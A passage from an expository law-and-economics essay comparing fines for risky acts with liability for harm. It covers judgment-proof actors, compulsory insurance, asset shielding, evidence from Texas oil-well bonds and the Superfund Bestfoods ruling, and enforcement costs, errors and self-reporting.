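With assets of 300, people can pay the act-based sanction in full, so it still produces the best outcome, while the harm-based sanction loses about half the possible benefit. With assets of 50, people cannot pay the act-based sanction in full, and 250 people go ahead who should not. The act-based sanction still does far better than the harm-based one, which deters almost nobody at that level of assets.

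These figures assume that the authority can't seize the gain, as when someone speeds to get home sooner. If the gain is cash that the actor still holds, the actor in Shavell's example needs 50 less in other assets, which means 450 if the authority punishes the harm and zero if it punishes the act. An authority that always detects the act can then deter even an actor with no other assets by taking back the proceeds.

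When neither fine would work, the state can use prison or prevent the act directly. Shavell suggested a court order may be the best way to control a firm that could do great harm but has few assets. He also noted that the threat of prison can influence people who have no money to lose.

### Remedies that keep the harm-based trigger

Legislators can also keep liability for harm and try to ensure that offenders can pay. One way is to require a minimum level of assets from anyone who engages in the activity. Shavell objected in 1986 that this excludes people who should take part. He imagined a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of losses but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who have less than that but would gladly pay the $100,000.

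Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, worked out how high a minimum asset requirement should be. Some requirement is worthwhile if the average gain from the activity is less than the expected harm when people take no care. The requirement should always be lower than the harm, because people whose assets fall just short of the harm already have nearly the right incentives. Excluding them prevents almost no bad decisions and also prevents some good ones.

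Compulsory liability insurance excludes fewer people than a minimum asset requirement, because people need only enough money to pay the premium. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, they expect to pay $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If the law makes them buy $500,000 of cover, the premium alone is $5,000.

Few such people would buy this insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 judgment spends 70% of the premium on covering the $70,000 they couldn't have paid anyway. In Shavell's model, risk-neutral actors who can't pay for the harm buy no insurance, and risk-averse actors buy it only if their assets are high enough.

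A second example compares a minimum asset requirement with compulsory insurance. An activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, whatever precautions people take, so the expected harm is 10. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one-third would gain 15, so only the second group should take part. A minimum asset requirement must be set at 50 to deter the first group, because someone with assets of 50 has an expected liability of 5. But this also excludes people in the second group who have less than 50. Compulsory insurance for the full harm costs 10, which deters the first group and lets anyone in the second group take part if they can pay the premium.

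The insurance turns a rare payment of 100 into a certain payment of 10. The premium therefore works much like an act-based penalty, except that an insurer sets it. It has the same weakness, since the insurer must be able to tell how dangerous each customer is.

If insurers can observe care and base premiums on it, compulsory insurance also improves care. In the $1 million example, a precaution that cuts the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $100 to the uninsured person, but it lowers the premium on $500,000 of cover by $500. If insurers can't observe care, the insurance can make people less careful. Shavell's utility, for example, might have a net worth of $200 million and a compulsory $1 billion policy. Because the policy protects the $200 million it could otherwise lose, the utility might cut back on safety inspections and staff training that don't affect its premium.

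The premium can reduce care even when an accident would bankrupt the actor with or without insurance. Suppose an actor has assets of 50 and can cut the chance of losing them from 15% to 10% through effort equivalent to 2.49. The effort saves 2.50 on average, so it is barely worthwhile. After paying a premium of 3 or 4, the actor has less to lose, and the effort is no longer worthwhile. Shavell used this example to show that a minimum asset rule can work better than compulsory insurance when insurers cannot monitor care.

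Lawmakers can also make someone else liable, such as the parent company, the general contractor or the bank that lent the money. This puts the assets of both parties at stake. A lender who can see how the borrower behaves will make safety a condition of the loan. One who can't will charge more, which leaves the borrower with fewer assets to lose and so less reason to take care. Shavell cites work by Pitchford and others that, for this reason, recommends holding lenders liable for only part of the harm. Liable parties may also reduce their capital to limit what they could lose, which makes their business somewhat less efficient.

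### Firms that shield their assets on purpose

The analysis so far has treated assets as fixed, but a firm that expects to face claims can arrange to own less. Suppose a firm with assets of 600 is considering the act in the running example, which is worth 50 to it. If it is liable for the harm, it expects to pay 60, which is enough to deter it. If it first moves 400 to its shareholders, it has only 200 left to lose, so its expected payment falls to 20 and the act becomes profitable. A fine of 100 for the act would still deter the firm, because the remaining 200 would cover it. To make the act profitable despite the fine, the firm would have to reduce its assets to less than 50, which is difficult for a business that needs equipment and working capital.

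Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, modelled an owner who does this by borrowing. Secured lenders collect before accident victims in a bankruptcy, so the owner can pledge the firm's assets to a lender and leave little for the victims. For a given amount of borrowing, secured debt gives the owner a stronger incentive to take care than unsecured debt or outside shareholders would, but the owner borrows too much, which weakens that incentive. Ranking victims ahead of all lenders would stop the excessive borrowing but reduce care in another way. Che and Spier preferred to let secured lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a fixed limit.

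American oil companies can shed the liability for plugging an old well by selling the well. Plugging costs money and earns nothing, so a well near the end of its life is worth most to a company that will never pay to plug it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, traced hundreds of thousands of well transfers between 1992 and 2023. Low-value wells were especially likely to go to low-value firms. Transferred wells later produced about as much as others but were less likely to be plugged. Some of these sales may have been efficient, since small firms can specialise in running old wells cheaply, which would explain the steady production but not the lower rate of plugging.

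ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* describes a company called Remnant that acquired several hundred ageing wells, most of them drilled decades earlier by larger companies. Remnant arrived in 2015 and filed for bankruptcy within four years, and its leaders moved assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Researchers and activists call the general practice "the playbook".

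### Evidence from oil wells and toxic waste

Two studies tested whether firms behave differently when they can no longer avoid paying their liabilities, or when avoiding them becomes easier. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examined a 2001 Texas law that made oil and gas producers buy a bond, a form of insurance against cleanup costs they might not pay. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), insurers based the premiums on a firm's ability to cover environmental costs and its safety record. Insurers could therefore observe some of what affected a firm's risk, and Shavell expected compulsory insurance to work best when they can.

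The law took effect in March 2002, but each firm had to comply only when it next renewed its annual licence. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare bonded firms with similar firms that were not yet bonded in the same month. Becoming bonded reduced output by about 5% among the smallest 80% of firms. In the three years before and after the rollout, licence renewal had no measurable effect.

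Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28.3% left the industry in the year of the rollout, up from 16.5% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate hardly changed, going from 7.0% to 7.1%.

Environmental damage also fell:

| Outcome | Change after the law |
|---|---|
| Wells abandoned without plugging, per lease held by exiting firms | Down 65% (down 76% among the smallest 80% of firms) |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down 22% to 24% |
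| Well blowouts, per active drilling rig | Down 69% (down 51% relative to Louisiana) |

These environmental estimates are less reliable than the one for output because they mostly compare Texas before and after the law and don't use the staggered renewals. Something else could have changed at the same time, although Boomhower found that the regulator's other new rules in 2001 and 2002 were mainly procedural. The comparison with Louisiana, which had no such law, makes a national cause less likely.

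The law seems to have worked partly by improving care and partly by driving out the firms with the worst records. Shavell warned that financial requirements can exclude firms whose business is worth its risks. The loss from such exclusions was probably small here, because most of the production moved to larger firms with better environmental records, and the production that stopped was expensive enough that its costs to society may have exceeded its benefits.

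The second study, *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021), looked at a change in the opposite direction. The American Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, often long after the sites have closed. A cleanup costs $43 million on average and sometimes bankrupts the company responsible. Until 1998, federal courts in some regions held a parent company liable if it controlled, or could have controlled, the subsidiary that ran the site. That year, in *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court limited liability to parents that ran the site themselves or had abused the corporate form. The study used the fact that this ruling changed the law only in the regions that had applied the broader tests, which contained about half of the plants.

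Akey and Appel studied plants belonging to 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003. They compared each affected plant with unaffected plants that had the same parent and with others that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the affected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground. They also became 15% to 17% less likely to modify their production processes to reduce pollution. Output and employment did not change significantly, so the extra pollution came from less care rather than more activity. Akey and Appel suggest that output held steady because the cost of controlling ground pollution is often fixed, and so doesn't affect how much a plant produces.

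The increase was concentrated in the less solvent subsidiaries. The theory predicts this, because a parent's liability matters only if the subsidiary can't pay. Plants report their own emissions, but they face penalties for false reports and none for high emissions. A harder problem is that the ruling may also have made the Environmental Protection Agency less willing to pursue subsidiaries close to insolvency, because it could expect to recover less. In that case, part of the increase came from a lower d(harm) rather than directly from the cap on what the polluter could pay.

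Both studies support the claim that liability for harm deters less when the offender has limited assets, but neither tests the alternative of punishing the risky act itself. The Superfund case gives some reason for caution about that alternative, because a separate federal law regulated how operating plants handled their waste throughout the period and didn't prevent the increase in pollution.

The Texas bonds were also small compared with the costs they were meant to cover. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that a company with 100 or more wells must post $250,000, while sealing an abandoned well and cleaning up the site usually costs $20,000 to $40,000. For a company with exactly 100 wells, the bond would cover at most an eighth of the cost of sealing and cleaning up all of them. The state legislature passed a bill in May 2025 requiring companies to plug wells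 that have been inactive for at least 15 years, according to the Texas Tribune (2025). Under that rule, a company can be required to plug a well while it is still in business and able to pay.

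## Deciding whether the authority knows enough to penalise the act

A fine for a risky act can deter people who could never pay for the harm, but the authority has to know how risky the act is before it can set the fine. The right fine is qh/d(act), which depends on the chance of harm (q) and its likely size (h). The right payment for harm, h/d(harm), is owed only after the harm has happened. A court can then measure the harm, so no official needs to estimate q.

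### Harm as evidence of danger

Shavell illustrates the argument with an exposed live wire. The danger depends on how likely people are to step on it, which the state may not know. The owner probably knows whether the wire lies across a footpath or behind a locked gate. Owners who must pay for injuries have a strong reason to cover a wire across a footpath and a weak reason to cover one behind a locked gate, and the state doesn't need to tell the two apart. A flat fine for exposed wires would be the same in both cases.

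An injury is also evidence of how dangerous the wire was. Suppose half of all exposed wires have a 10% chance of injuring someone in a year, and the rest have a 1% chance. After an injury, the probability that the wire is the more dangerous kind rises from 50% to 91%. A year without an injury lowers it only to 48%. This fits Shavell's view that courts find it harder to judge behaviour when it has caused no harm.

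The argument reverses when the state knows more than the actor. Shavell's example is an insecticide that causes cancer, a danger known to the state but not to the user. Liability won't deter a user who sees no risk. Shavell suggests that the state might prevent the product's use, because a sanction based on its expected danger would also tend to be ineffective. That objection to sanctions is weaker if the state publishes a fine for using a named chemical, since users need to know only the fine.

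The state could also warn users about the risk, and then their lack of information would no longer be a reason to intervene early. But warnings can be expensive, and some risks are too technical to explain.

### One standard for actors who differ

Shavell's 1984 model compares liability with a regulatory standard when the harm h that an accident would do differs between actors. Each actor knows its own h, but the regulator knows only how h is distributed across the group.

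As in the model of judgment-proof actors, the ideal level of care, x, minimises x + q(x)h. At that level, the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected harm. Each dollar of care prevents more expected harm when h is larger, so more dangerous actors should spend more on care.

Under strict liability, an actor instead minimises x + q(x) × d(harm) × min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the actor's assets. Proposition 1 of the model follows from this formula. Actors take the ideal amount of care only if victims always sue and the actor can pay in full. Otherwise they take too little. They take more care as the harm they could do increases, but only until it equals their assets.

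Under regulation, every actor must meet the same standard, s. The best standard is the s that minimises s + q(s) × (average h). This equals the ideal care for an actor who poses the average harm (Proposition 2), so less dangerous actors spend too much on care and more dangerous ones spend too little. However, the standard doesn't weaken when victims fail to sue or actors have few assets.

Proposition 3 compares the two:

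- For any given level of assets, there is a cut-off chance of being sued. Regulation does better below it and liability does better above it. If assets are low enough, the cut-off can reach 100%, so that liability never does better.
- For any given chance of being sued, there is a similar cut-off for assets.
- If the chance of being sued is below 100%, or assets are below the average harm, regulation does better as long as the harms that different actors could cause are close enough to the average.

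In Shavell's numerical example, the harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000, in steps of $1,000. Each extra $10 of care cuts the chance of an accident by about 63%. The best single standard requires about $86 of care. The table shows what three of the actors would spend.

| Harm the actor could cause | Ideal care | Care under the standard | Care under liability: assets $80,000, 90% chance of suit | Care under liability: assets $60,000, 50% chance of suit |
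|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $69 | $86 | $68 | $62 |
| $55,000 | $86 | $86 | $85 | $79 |
| $100,000 | $92 | $86 | $89 | $80 |

The standard costs society, on average, about $1.50 more per actor than ideal care would. Liability costs only about 10 cents more than ideal care when actors have $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued, but about $4.80 more when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance. In the second case the standard does better, even though it fits hardly anyone exactly.

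Shavell then split the harm into two parts, one that only the individual actor knows and one, shared by all actors, that only the regulator knows. Regulation does better if the shared part is much larger than actors expect, but a moderate surprise may not be enough. In his example, actors expect the shared part to be $10,000 on average. Even when it is $20,000, liability beats regulation if actors have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, because their knowledge of their own risks matters more than their ignorance of the shared part.

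### One fine for actors who differ

In the 1984 model, an actor must meet the standard, whereas a fine lets the actor go ahead and pay. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, came closer to an act-based sanction by comparing liability with a tax on a harmful activity, such as shipping oil. He assumed that the tax depends only on how much oil a company ships, not on the strength of the tanker's hull or how badly a spill would hurt local fishing and tourism. The best tax then equals the average expected harm, which discourages safe shippers too much and dangerous ones too little.

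The same thing happens in the running example if people pose different risks. Suppose 500 people have a 5% chance of causing harm of 1,000 and another 500 have a 15% chance. The gains in each group are spread evenly between 0 and 200. The authority can't tell the groups apart, so it fines everyone 100 for the act, and half of each group goes ahead. Ideally, 375 of the safer people and only 125 of the more dangerous ones would go ahead, which is what happens if everyone who causes harm has to pay for it.

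| Chance of harm in the two groups | Net benefit: fine of 100 for the act | Net benefit: payment of 1,000 for harm, everyone pays | Net benefit: payment of 1,000 for harm, half escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 15% | 25,000 | 31,250 | about 23,400 |
| 9% and 11% | 25,000 | 25,250 | about 18,900 |

Liability does better than the fine if more than about 55% of those who cause harm have to pay when the groups differ a lot, or more than about 90% when the groups are nearly the same. If half of those who cause harm escape liability, an authority could use the probability multiplier and charge 2,000, which would restore liability's advantage if people could afford it. Shavell left the multiplier out because the larger penalty might exceed the injurer's assets.

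A tax also fails to reward precautions that the authority can't check. Shavell mentions training a tanker's crew, hiring a pilot boat to guide it into port and installing sonar. In his model, the owner takes no precautions under the tax and some under liability. If the owner might escape a lawsuit, however, they take fewer precautions under liability than would be ideal.

Shavell conjectured that taxes may work better for pollution of the atmosphere and large bodies of water. A unit of a pollutant may do about the same harm whoever releases it, and victims struggle to prove where it came from. He expected liability to work better for most other risks, such as oil spills and crane accidents, because they vary more and give people more opportunities to take precautions.

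### Choosing an act that officials can judge

The authority can reserve act-based sanctions for conduct it knows to be dangerous, so it doesn't have to put a price on every risk. Shavell gives the examples of driving fast through a school zone and transporting explosives through a tunnel, which almost everyone recognises as too risky. The right way to pasteurise milk is also fairly easy to establish. By contrast, an official would know very little about the chance that an owner chopping down a particular tree will damage a neighbour's garage. Shavell thinks the law broadly follows this pattern, but only very approximately, because interest groups and other factors also influence what governments regulate.

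The same distinction applies within a single building. Shavell points out that fire regulations require sprinklers but don't normally say how much wood a hotel may store in its basement. A regulator can judge fairly easily whether sprinklers are worth their cost. The right amount of wood is harder to determine, since it might depend on the basement's layout and what else the hotel keeps there. Sprinklers are also easy to check, whereas ensuring that people use barbecue grills safely would often take continuous monitoring.

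A fine for missing sprinklers therefore does nothing about the wood, while liability for fire damage would give the owner a reason to deal with both.

Legislators could try to close this gap with an open standard, such as a fine for creating an "unreasonable risk" of fire. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when officials work out what the law requires, which is before people act for a rule and afterwards for a standard. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply.

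A rule is therefore more worthwhile when it will apply to many similar acts. Suppose that a rule costs 100,000 more to create than a standard, but saves 500 in legal advice and hearings each time the act occurs. The rule becomes cheaper after 200 acts. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to obey a rule than a standard if it is cheaper to find out how the rule applies to them.

An open standard lets officials put off estimating q until after the act. This helps if they learn more about the risk in the meantime, but an act-based sanction often applies when there has been no accident to learn from. People also have to guess what the officials will decide. If they expect a 30% chance of a fine of 100, the expected fine is 30, which would deter someone who gains 25 from an act with an expected harm of 10 but not someone who gains 50 from an act with an expected harm of 100.

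Kaplow separates the question of how detailed a law should be from the choice between a rule and a standard. For example, a rule that requires sprinklers in every hotel with more than ten rooms might cover a low-risk stone building and leave out a small wooden hostel. The authority could reduce both errors by adding building materials to the rule, without switching to an open standard. But it would need to know how much the materials affect the risk.

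### What happens when the estimate is wrong

An authority that knows which act to penalise can still misjudge how often the act causes harm. In the original version of the running example, where all 1,000 people have a 10% chance of causing harm, the right fine for the act is 100 and the net benefit is 25,000.

If the authority underestimates q tenfold, at 1%, it sets the fine at 10. Then 950 people go ahead instead of 500, and the net benefit falls to 4,750. If it overestimates q tenfold, at 100%, it sets the fine at 1,000 and nobody goes ahead, so the net benefit is zero.

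Neither error affects a harm-based sanction, because the authority charges 1,000 when the harm occurs. But that sanction works well only if the actors know q. If they think q is 1%, they expect to pay 10 on average, and 950 of them go ahead. The next table assumes that the authority catches everyone and that they can all pay.

| Who is wrong about q | Net benefit: fine for the act | Net benefit: payment for harm |
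|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| The authority thinks it is 1% | 4,750 | 25,000 |
| The authority thinks it is 100% | 0 | 25,000 |
| The actors think it is 1% | 25,000 | 4,750 |
| The actors think it is 100% | 25,000 | 0 |

The authority can raise the payment for harm to offset the actors' optimism, but it then has to know both the true q and what the actors believe q to be, so it loses the main advantage of waiting for harm.

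Whether a fine that is too low does more damage than one that is too high depends on how much people gain from the act. Suppose the gains are spread between 0 and 2,000 instead, so that most acts are well worth their expected harm of 100. A fine of 10 then loses only about 2,000 of the possible net benefit, while a fine of 1,000 loses more than 200,000. If the gains run only from 0 to 110, nearly all acts do more harm than good. A fine of 1,000 then loses less than 500, while a fine of 10 loses almost 37,000. An authority that is unsure about q should therefore find out roughly how valuable the act is, even if it can't observe each person's gain.

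### When nobody knows the risk

The argument for waiting until harm occurs relies on the actor knowing something that the authority doesn't. If neither knows q and both have the same beliefs about it, the two sanctions deter equally, as long as the actor can pay and the detection rates are equal. Suppose both think q is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. The average is 10%, so the authority sets the fine for the act at 100. If it instead fined the actor 1,000 for causing harm, a risk-neutral actor would also expect to pay 100.

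The right fine depends on the probability-weighted average of the possible values of q, which can be far from the most likely value. If there is a 90% chance that q is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 10%, the average is 1.09%. For a harm of 1,000, the fine should then be 10.90, although the most likely value of q would give a fine of only 1. The less likely value contributes 10 of the 10.90, and it is often the one with the least evidence behind it.

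The authority can quickly estimate q, the chance that an act causes harm, if accidents are common. When 500 people a year commit an act with a 10% chance of harm, there will be about 50 accidents in the first year. But if the chance is 0.01%, the same number of acts will produce about one accident every 20 years. If 500 acts cause no accidents, q could still be anything up to about 0.6%, at the 95% confidence level. For an accident that would do 1,000,000 of harm, the right fine could then be anywhere from almost nothing to about 6,000.

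An actor could also investigate the risk before acting, and the harm-based sanction encourages this more than a fixed fine for the act. Suppose an actor gains 50 from the act and thinks that q is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Under either sanction, the actor doesn't go ahead, because 50 is less than the expected cost of 100. Now suppose a test would reveal the true value of q. Under the harm-based sanction, the actor would go ahead if q turned out to be 1%, and would gain 40 after expected payments of 10. There is a 50% chance of that result, so the test is worth 20 to the actor and to society. Under a fixed fine of 100, the test is worth nothing to the actor, because the fine is the same whatever the result.

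The harm-based sanction loses much of this advantage when the actor can't pay. With assets of 300, the same actor expects to lose only 30, so it goes ahead without the test. The test would now be worth 70 to society, because it would replace an average loss of 50 with an average gain of 20, but it would be worth only 3.50 to the actor. An authority could fine people who skip the test. It would need to know that the test is worth its cost, but it wouldn't need to know q.

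## Counting the costs, errors and side effects

Even an authority that knows how dangerous an act is has to deal with all the people who commit it, most of whom never hurt anyone. Shavell guessed that penalising all behaviour that could lead to a tort would produce at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does now. Courts would face millions of instances of bad driving a day, as well as every uncleared icy pavement.

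Shavell called much of this discussion conjectural and gave no data for the figure, but the reasoning is simple. If the authority catches everyone, punishing acts produces 1/q times as many cases as punishing harm, where q is the chance that an act causes harm. In the running example q is 10%, so there are ten times as many cases (500 rather than 50). The increase would be a thousandfold if one act in a thousand caused harm.

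### When random checks solve the problem

The authority can check a random sample of acts and apply the probability multiplier to the fine. Suppose people commit an act a million times a year, each act has a 0.1% chance of causing harm of 100,000, and the authority finds everyone who causes harm. The expected harm per act is 100.

| What the authority penalises | Cases a year | Penalty in each case |
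|---|---|---|
| Every act | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| A random 5% of acts | 50,000 | 2,000 |
| A random 0.1% of acts | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Harm only | about 1,000 | 100,000 |

If the authority checks so few acts that the caseload is no larger than under a harm-based sanction, the fine is just as large, and actors with few assets can't pay it. Checking 5% of acts is a compromise that produces 50 times as many cases as the harm-based sanction but reduces the fine to one-fiftieth the size.

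Cases also differ in cost. If the state spends 50 to process a ticket for an unmarked exit and 50,000 on a trial about who caused a fatal fire, a thousand tickets cost as much as one trial. The caseload is therefore a strong objection to act-based sanctions when each case needs a hearing about whether the conduct was dangerous, but a weak one when an official can settle the matter on the spot. And if the fine leads nearly every hotel to mark its exits, there will be few cases of any kind, though the authority must still pay for inspections.

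### Patrols and investigations

Officials can monitor for offences that nobody has reported, or they can investigate after learning that something has happened. Sanctions for risky acts depend mostly on monitoring, while sanctions for harm can rely more on investigation because victims often report the harm.

In *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1992) start from the fact that a regulator can investigate serious offences more intensively than minor ones, whereas a patrol can't adjust its effort to offences it hasn't found. They conclude that the regulator has to monitor with patrols if reports are unreliable or investigations are too expensive. In that case, it should leave small offences to the patrols, with fines that rise with severity. For large offences, it should set the maximum fine and vary how often it investigates. A coastguard following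 this advice would fine polluters for small oil spills that its boats found, and would investigate only large ones.

Waiting for a report of harm loses its usual advantage if the harm goes unnoticed. Garoupa and Obidzinski mention a model by Innes (2004) in which officials rarely discover accidents but always penalise careless conduct. They call this paradoxical, since an accident is usually easier to notice than the carelessness behind it. But it could arise with an underground tank that has no lining. An inspector can see at once that the lining is missing, while the chemicals seep unnoticed into the groundwater for years.

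### Penalising people by mistake

When most inspected acts are safe, even accurate inspectors can penalise more innocent people than guilty ones. Suppose inspectors visit 10,000 hotels, of which 200 lack working sprinklers. They catch 95% of the violators and wrongly fine 3% of the owners who comply. They fine 190 violators and 294 innocent owners, so 61% of the fines are mistakes, even though the inspectors judge about 97% of hotels correctly.

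Now suppose the authority checks for sprinklers only after a serious fire. Hotels without sprinklers have a 10% chance of such a fire each year, and hotels with them have a 0.1% chance. About 20 violators and 10 other hotels therefore have a serious fire each year. With the same error rates, the authority fines 19 violators a year and an innocent owner about once every three years.

This advantage depends on the fire being good evidence of a violation and on officials knowing whose conduct caused the harm. They know which hotel burned down, but Shavell points out that certain cancers have many possible causes and that food poisoning can be hard to trace. Sanctions based on those harms might penalise the wrong firm.

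Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Fining the innocent makes obeying the law less worthwhile, and missing the guilty lowers the expected penalty for breaking it. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the fine has to rise to make up for both kinds of error. With the inspectors above, an owner who breaks the rule has a 95% chance of a fine after an inspection, and one who complies has a 3% chance. Breaking the rule raises the chance of a fine by only 92 percentage points, so a fine of 100 should become about 109. If the inspectors missed 20% of violators and wrongly fined 30% of innocent owners, the difference would be 50 points and the fine would have to be 200. Innocent owners would then pay an average of 60 per inspection.

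*Optimal Multistage Adjudication* (Kaplow, 2017) studies how such mistakes discourage, or "chill", harmless conduct. A doctor who fears a malpractice suit may practise defensive medicine or refuse high-risk patients. A firm may avoid low introductory prices because a court could mistake them for predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out competitors). The cost of a legal defence also discourages harmless conduct, because even people whom the court clears have to pay it.

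In Kaplow's model, the 61% figure is also a poor guide to how much conduct the fines discourage, because a compliant owner cares about their own chance of a wrongful fine. That chance is 3% per inspection whether 2% of the other hotels break the rule or half of them do. The proportion of innocent people among those accused matters mainly for the cost of the proceedings.

Error can also lead people to take too much care. A driver who knows that speed cameras are slightly inaccurate may drive well below the limit. Polinsky and Shavell find that people will often take excessive care when the authority measures care imprecisely, because extra care reduces the chance of a mistaken penalty. The problem is smaller when compliance is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers.

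Dishonest inspectors weaken deterrence, as inaccurate ones do. In one of Polinsky and Shavell's examples, an offender who owes a $100 fine pays the inspector a $50 bribe instead, which halves the penalty. In another, violators expect to pay $1,000, but innocent people also expect to pay $200 because officials may frame them or extort money from them, so breaking the law costs only $800 more than obeying it. Sanctions for risky acts are probably more open to bribery than sanctions for harm, because an act that hurt nobody leaves no victim to complain when an inspector ignores it.

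### Limiting the damage

A harm-based sanction still gives the actor a reason to be careful after the risky act. Suppose a substandard tank starts to leak, and spending 200 on containment would reduce the harm from 1,000 to 400. If the owner has to pay for the harm, spending the 200 reduces that payment by 600, but it would not reduce a flat fine of 100 for using the tank.

The incentive disappears if the owner has assets of only 300, which they would lose whether the harm was 400 or 1,000. The authority could add a separate fine for failing to contain leaks, but it would need to know what the owner could have done in time.

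### Hiding the act or the culprit

Actors can also spend money on avoiding detection. They have to hide every risky act under an act-based sanction, whereas under a harm-based one they can wait and hide their involvement only if harm occurs.

Suppose that anyone in the running example can be sure of escaping a penalty by spending 80 on concealment. If the authority fines the act, everyone who commits it spends the 80 to avoid a fine of 100. If it penalises only harm, people spend the 80 only in the 10% of cases where harm occurs, an average of 8 per act. The table shows the results for the 1,000 people whose gains are spread evenly between 0 and 200.

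| Penalty | People who go ahead | Spent on concealment | Benefits minus harm and concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for the act | 600 | 48,000 | −24,000 |
| 1,000 for the harm | 960 | about 7,700 | about −3,800 |

The act-based sanction deters more people but has the worse result, because those who still commit the act waste so much on concealment. Both sanctions have a negative net benefit, so having no penalty, with a net benefit of zero, would be better than either.

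These figures assume that hiding the act is as easy as hiding who caused the harm, which is unusual. If it costs more than 1,000 to hide who caused the harm, nobody tries, and the harm-based sanction produces the full net benefit of 25,000. A cost that high is plausible when a crane falls, but much less plausible when a ship releases oil at night far from land.

The law can also penalise concealment. Shavell notes that the victim of an ordinary crash usually knows whom to sue, but a driver who flees may be guilty of a crime, which brings in the police. A penalty for fleeing is act-based, but it helps a harm-based sanction work.

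### Avoiding knowledge of the danger

An actor may prefer not to learn how dangerous an act is if knowing would increase the penalty. In the earlier example of an optional safety test, the actor gains 50 from an act that is equally likely to have a 1% or a 19% chance of causing harm. The test is worth 20 to the actor under a harm-based sanction and nothing under a fixed fine.

Now suppose the authority fines people 190, but only if they go ahead knowing that the chance of harm is 19%. An actor who skips the test goes ahead and gains 50. An actor who takes it has a 50% chance of learning that the act is dangerous and giving it up, so the average gain falls to 25. The actor is therefore better off skipping even a free test, and society then loses 70, as it did when the actor couldn't pay for the harm.

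An act-based sanction can avoid this problem if the fine depends on the test result. The authority could charge 10 after a good result, 190 after a bad one and 100 to anyone who hasn't taken the test. The test would then be worth 20 to the actor, as it is under the harm-based sanction. But if actors could hide bad results, those who got one would claim not to have taken the test and pay only 100.

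Harm-based sanctions can discourage testing too. Suppose a court triples the payment for harm, from 1,000 to 3,000, if the actor knew that the chance of harm was 19%. Someone who gains 300 from the act expects to keep 200 after liability if they don't take the test. If they take it and learn that the risk is low, they go ahead and expect to keep 290. If they learn that the chance of harm is 19%, they stop, because the expected payment would be 570. The two results are equally likely, so their average gain with the test is 145, which is 55 less than without it.

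In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), Shavell found that strict liability leads people to acquire the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, according to Bajtelsmit and Thistle's *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (2014). The result for negligence depends on the details of the rule, such as whether a court considers only the care people took or also whether they informed themselves. Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 article that negligence can make people seek too much information, because those who meet the standard escape liability.

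Those results leave out insurance, which can weaken the incentive to learn even under strict liability. In Bajtelsmit and Thistle's model, a person who doesn't know how much harm they could do can buy insurance at an average price, but someone who finds out first may face a higher premium. So a risk-averse person may prefer not to know, even when the information is free and would help them choose the right precautions. Bajtelsmit and Thistle add that their analysis of negligence also applies to regulatory standards backed by fines, but not to penalties that insurance can't cover, such as prison.

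### Lower penalties for people who report themselves

An authority can spend less on detection by fining people less if they report themselves. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection, which costs an offender $100 on average. If the fine for those who come forward is $99, offenders will report themselves, and almost as many people will be deterred as before.

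Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, proved that any enforcement scheme with a positive chance of detection can be improved by letting offenders report themselves and make a small, certain payment instead of risking a large one. The same people commit the act, but the authority no longer has to examine those who have reported it. Risk-averse offenders also benefit, because the payment is certain.

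In their model the authority examines people at random, and self-reporting saves much more if people report acts rather than harm. Suppose each of the 1,000 people in the running example has a 10% chance of being examined. Without self-reporting, the authority carries out 100 examinations. If it fines the act, the 500 people who commit it report themselves, and the authority examines 10% of the other 500, or 50 people. If it penalises harm, only about 50 people have harm to report, so it still carries out about 95 examinations.

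This comparison makes act-based sanctions look better than they are when officials learn of harm from victims, because officials then don't need to examine people at random. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that the advantage of self-reporting depends on the method of enforcement, and that there can be none. For instance, Polinsky and Shavell point out that a police officer waiting for speeders has to stay at the roadside even if one driver confesses.

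Self-reporting can also reduce harm. A firm that promptly reports a toxic leak makes it easier to contain, and one that reports a weak tank before it leaks gives officials a chance to prevent the harm. American law requires both kinds of report. Kaplow and Shavell cite penalties for failing to report releases of hazardous substances and breaches of product safety law. But a firm can only report what it knows, so a rule that discourages testing also reduces reporting.

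### Punishing failed attempts

Criminal law uses an act-based sanction when it punishes attempts, such as shooting at someone and missing. Shavell, who wrote a 1990 article on attempts, explains in later work that people who commit serious crimes often have little money and a good chance of escaping punishment, so punishing only completed crimes would deter too few of them.

Suppose gunmen hit their victims 40% of the time, and the police catch half of all gunmen whether they hit or miss. If the law punishes only those who hit, a gunman has a 20% chance of going to prison. Punishing failed attempts as well raises that chance to 50% without lengthening any sentence. Where sentences are already at their maximum, this may be one of the few ways left to increase deterrence.

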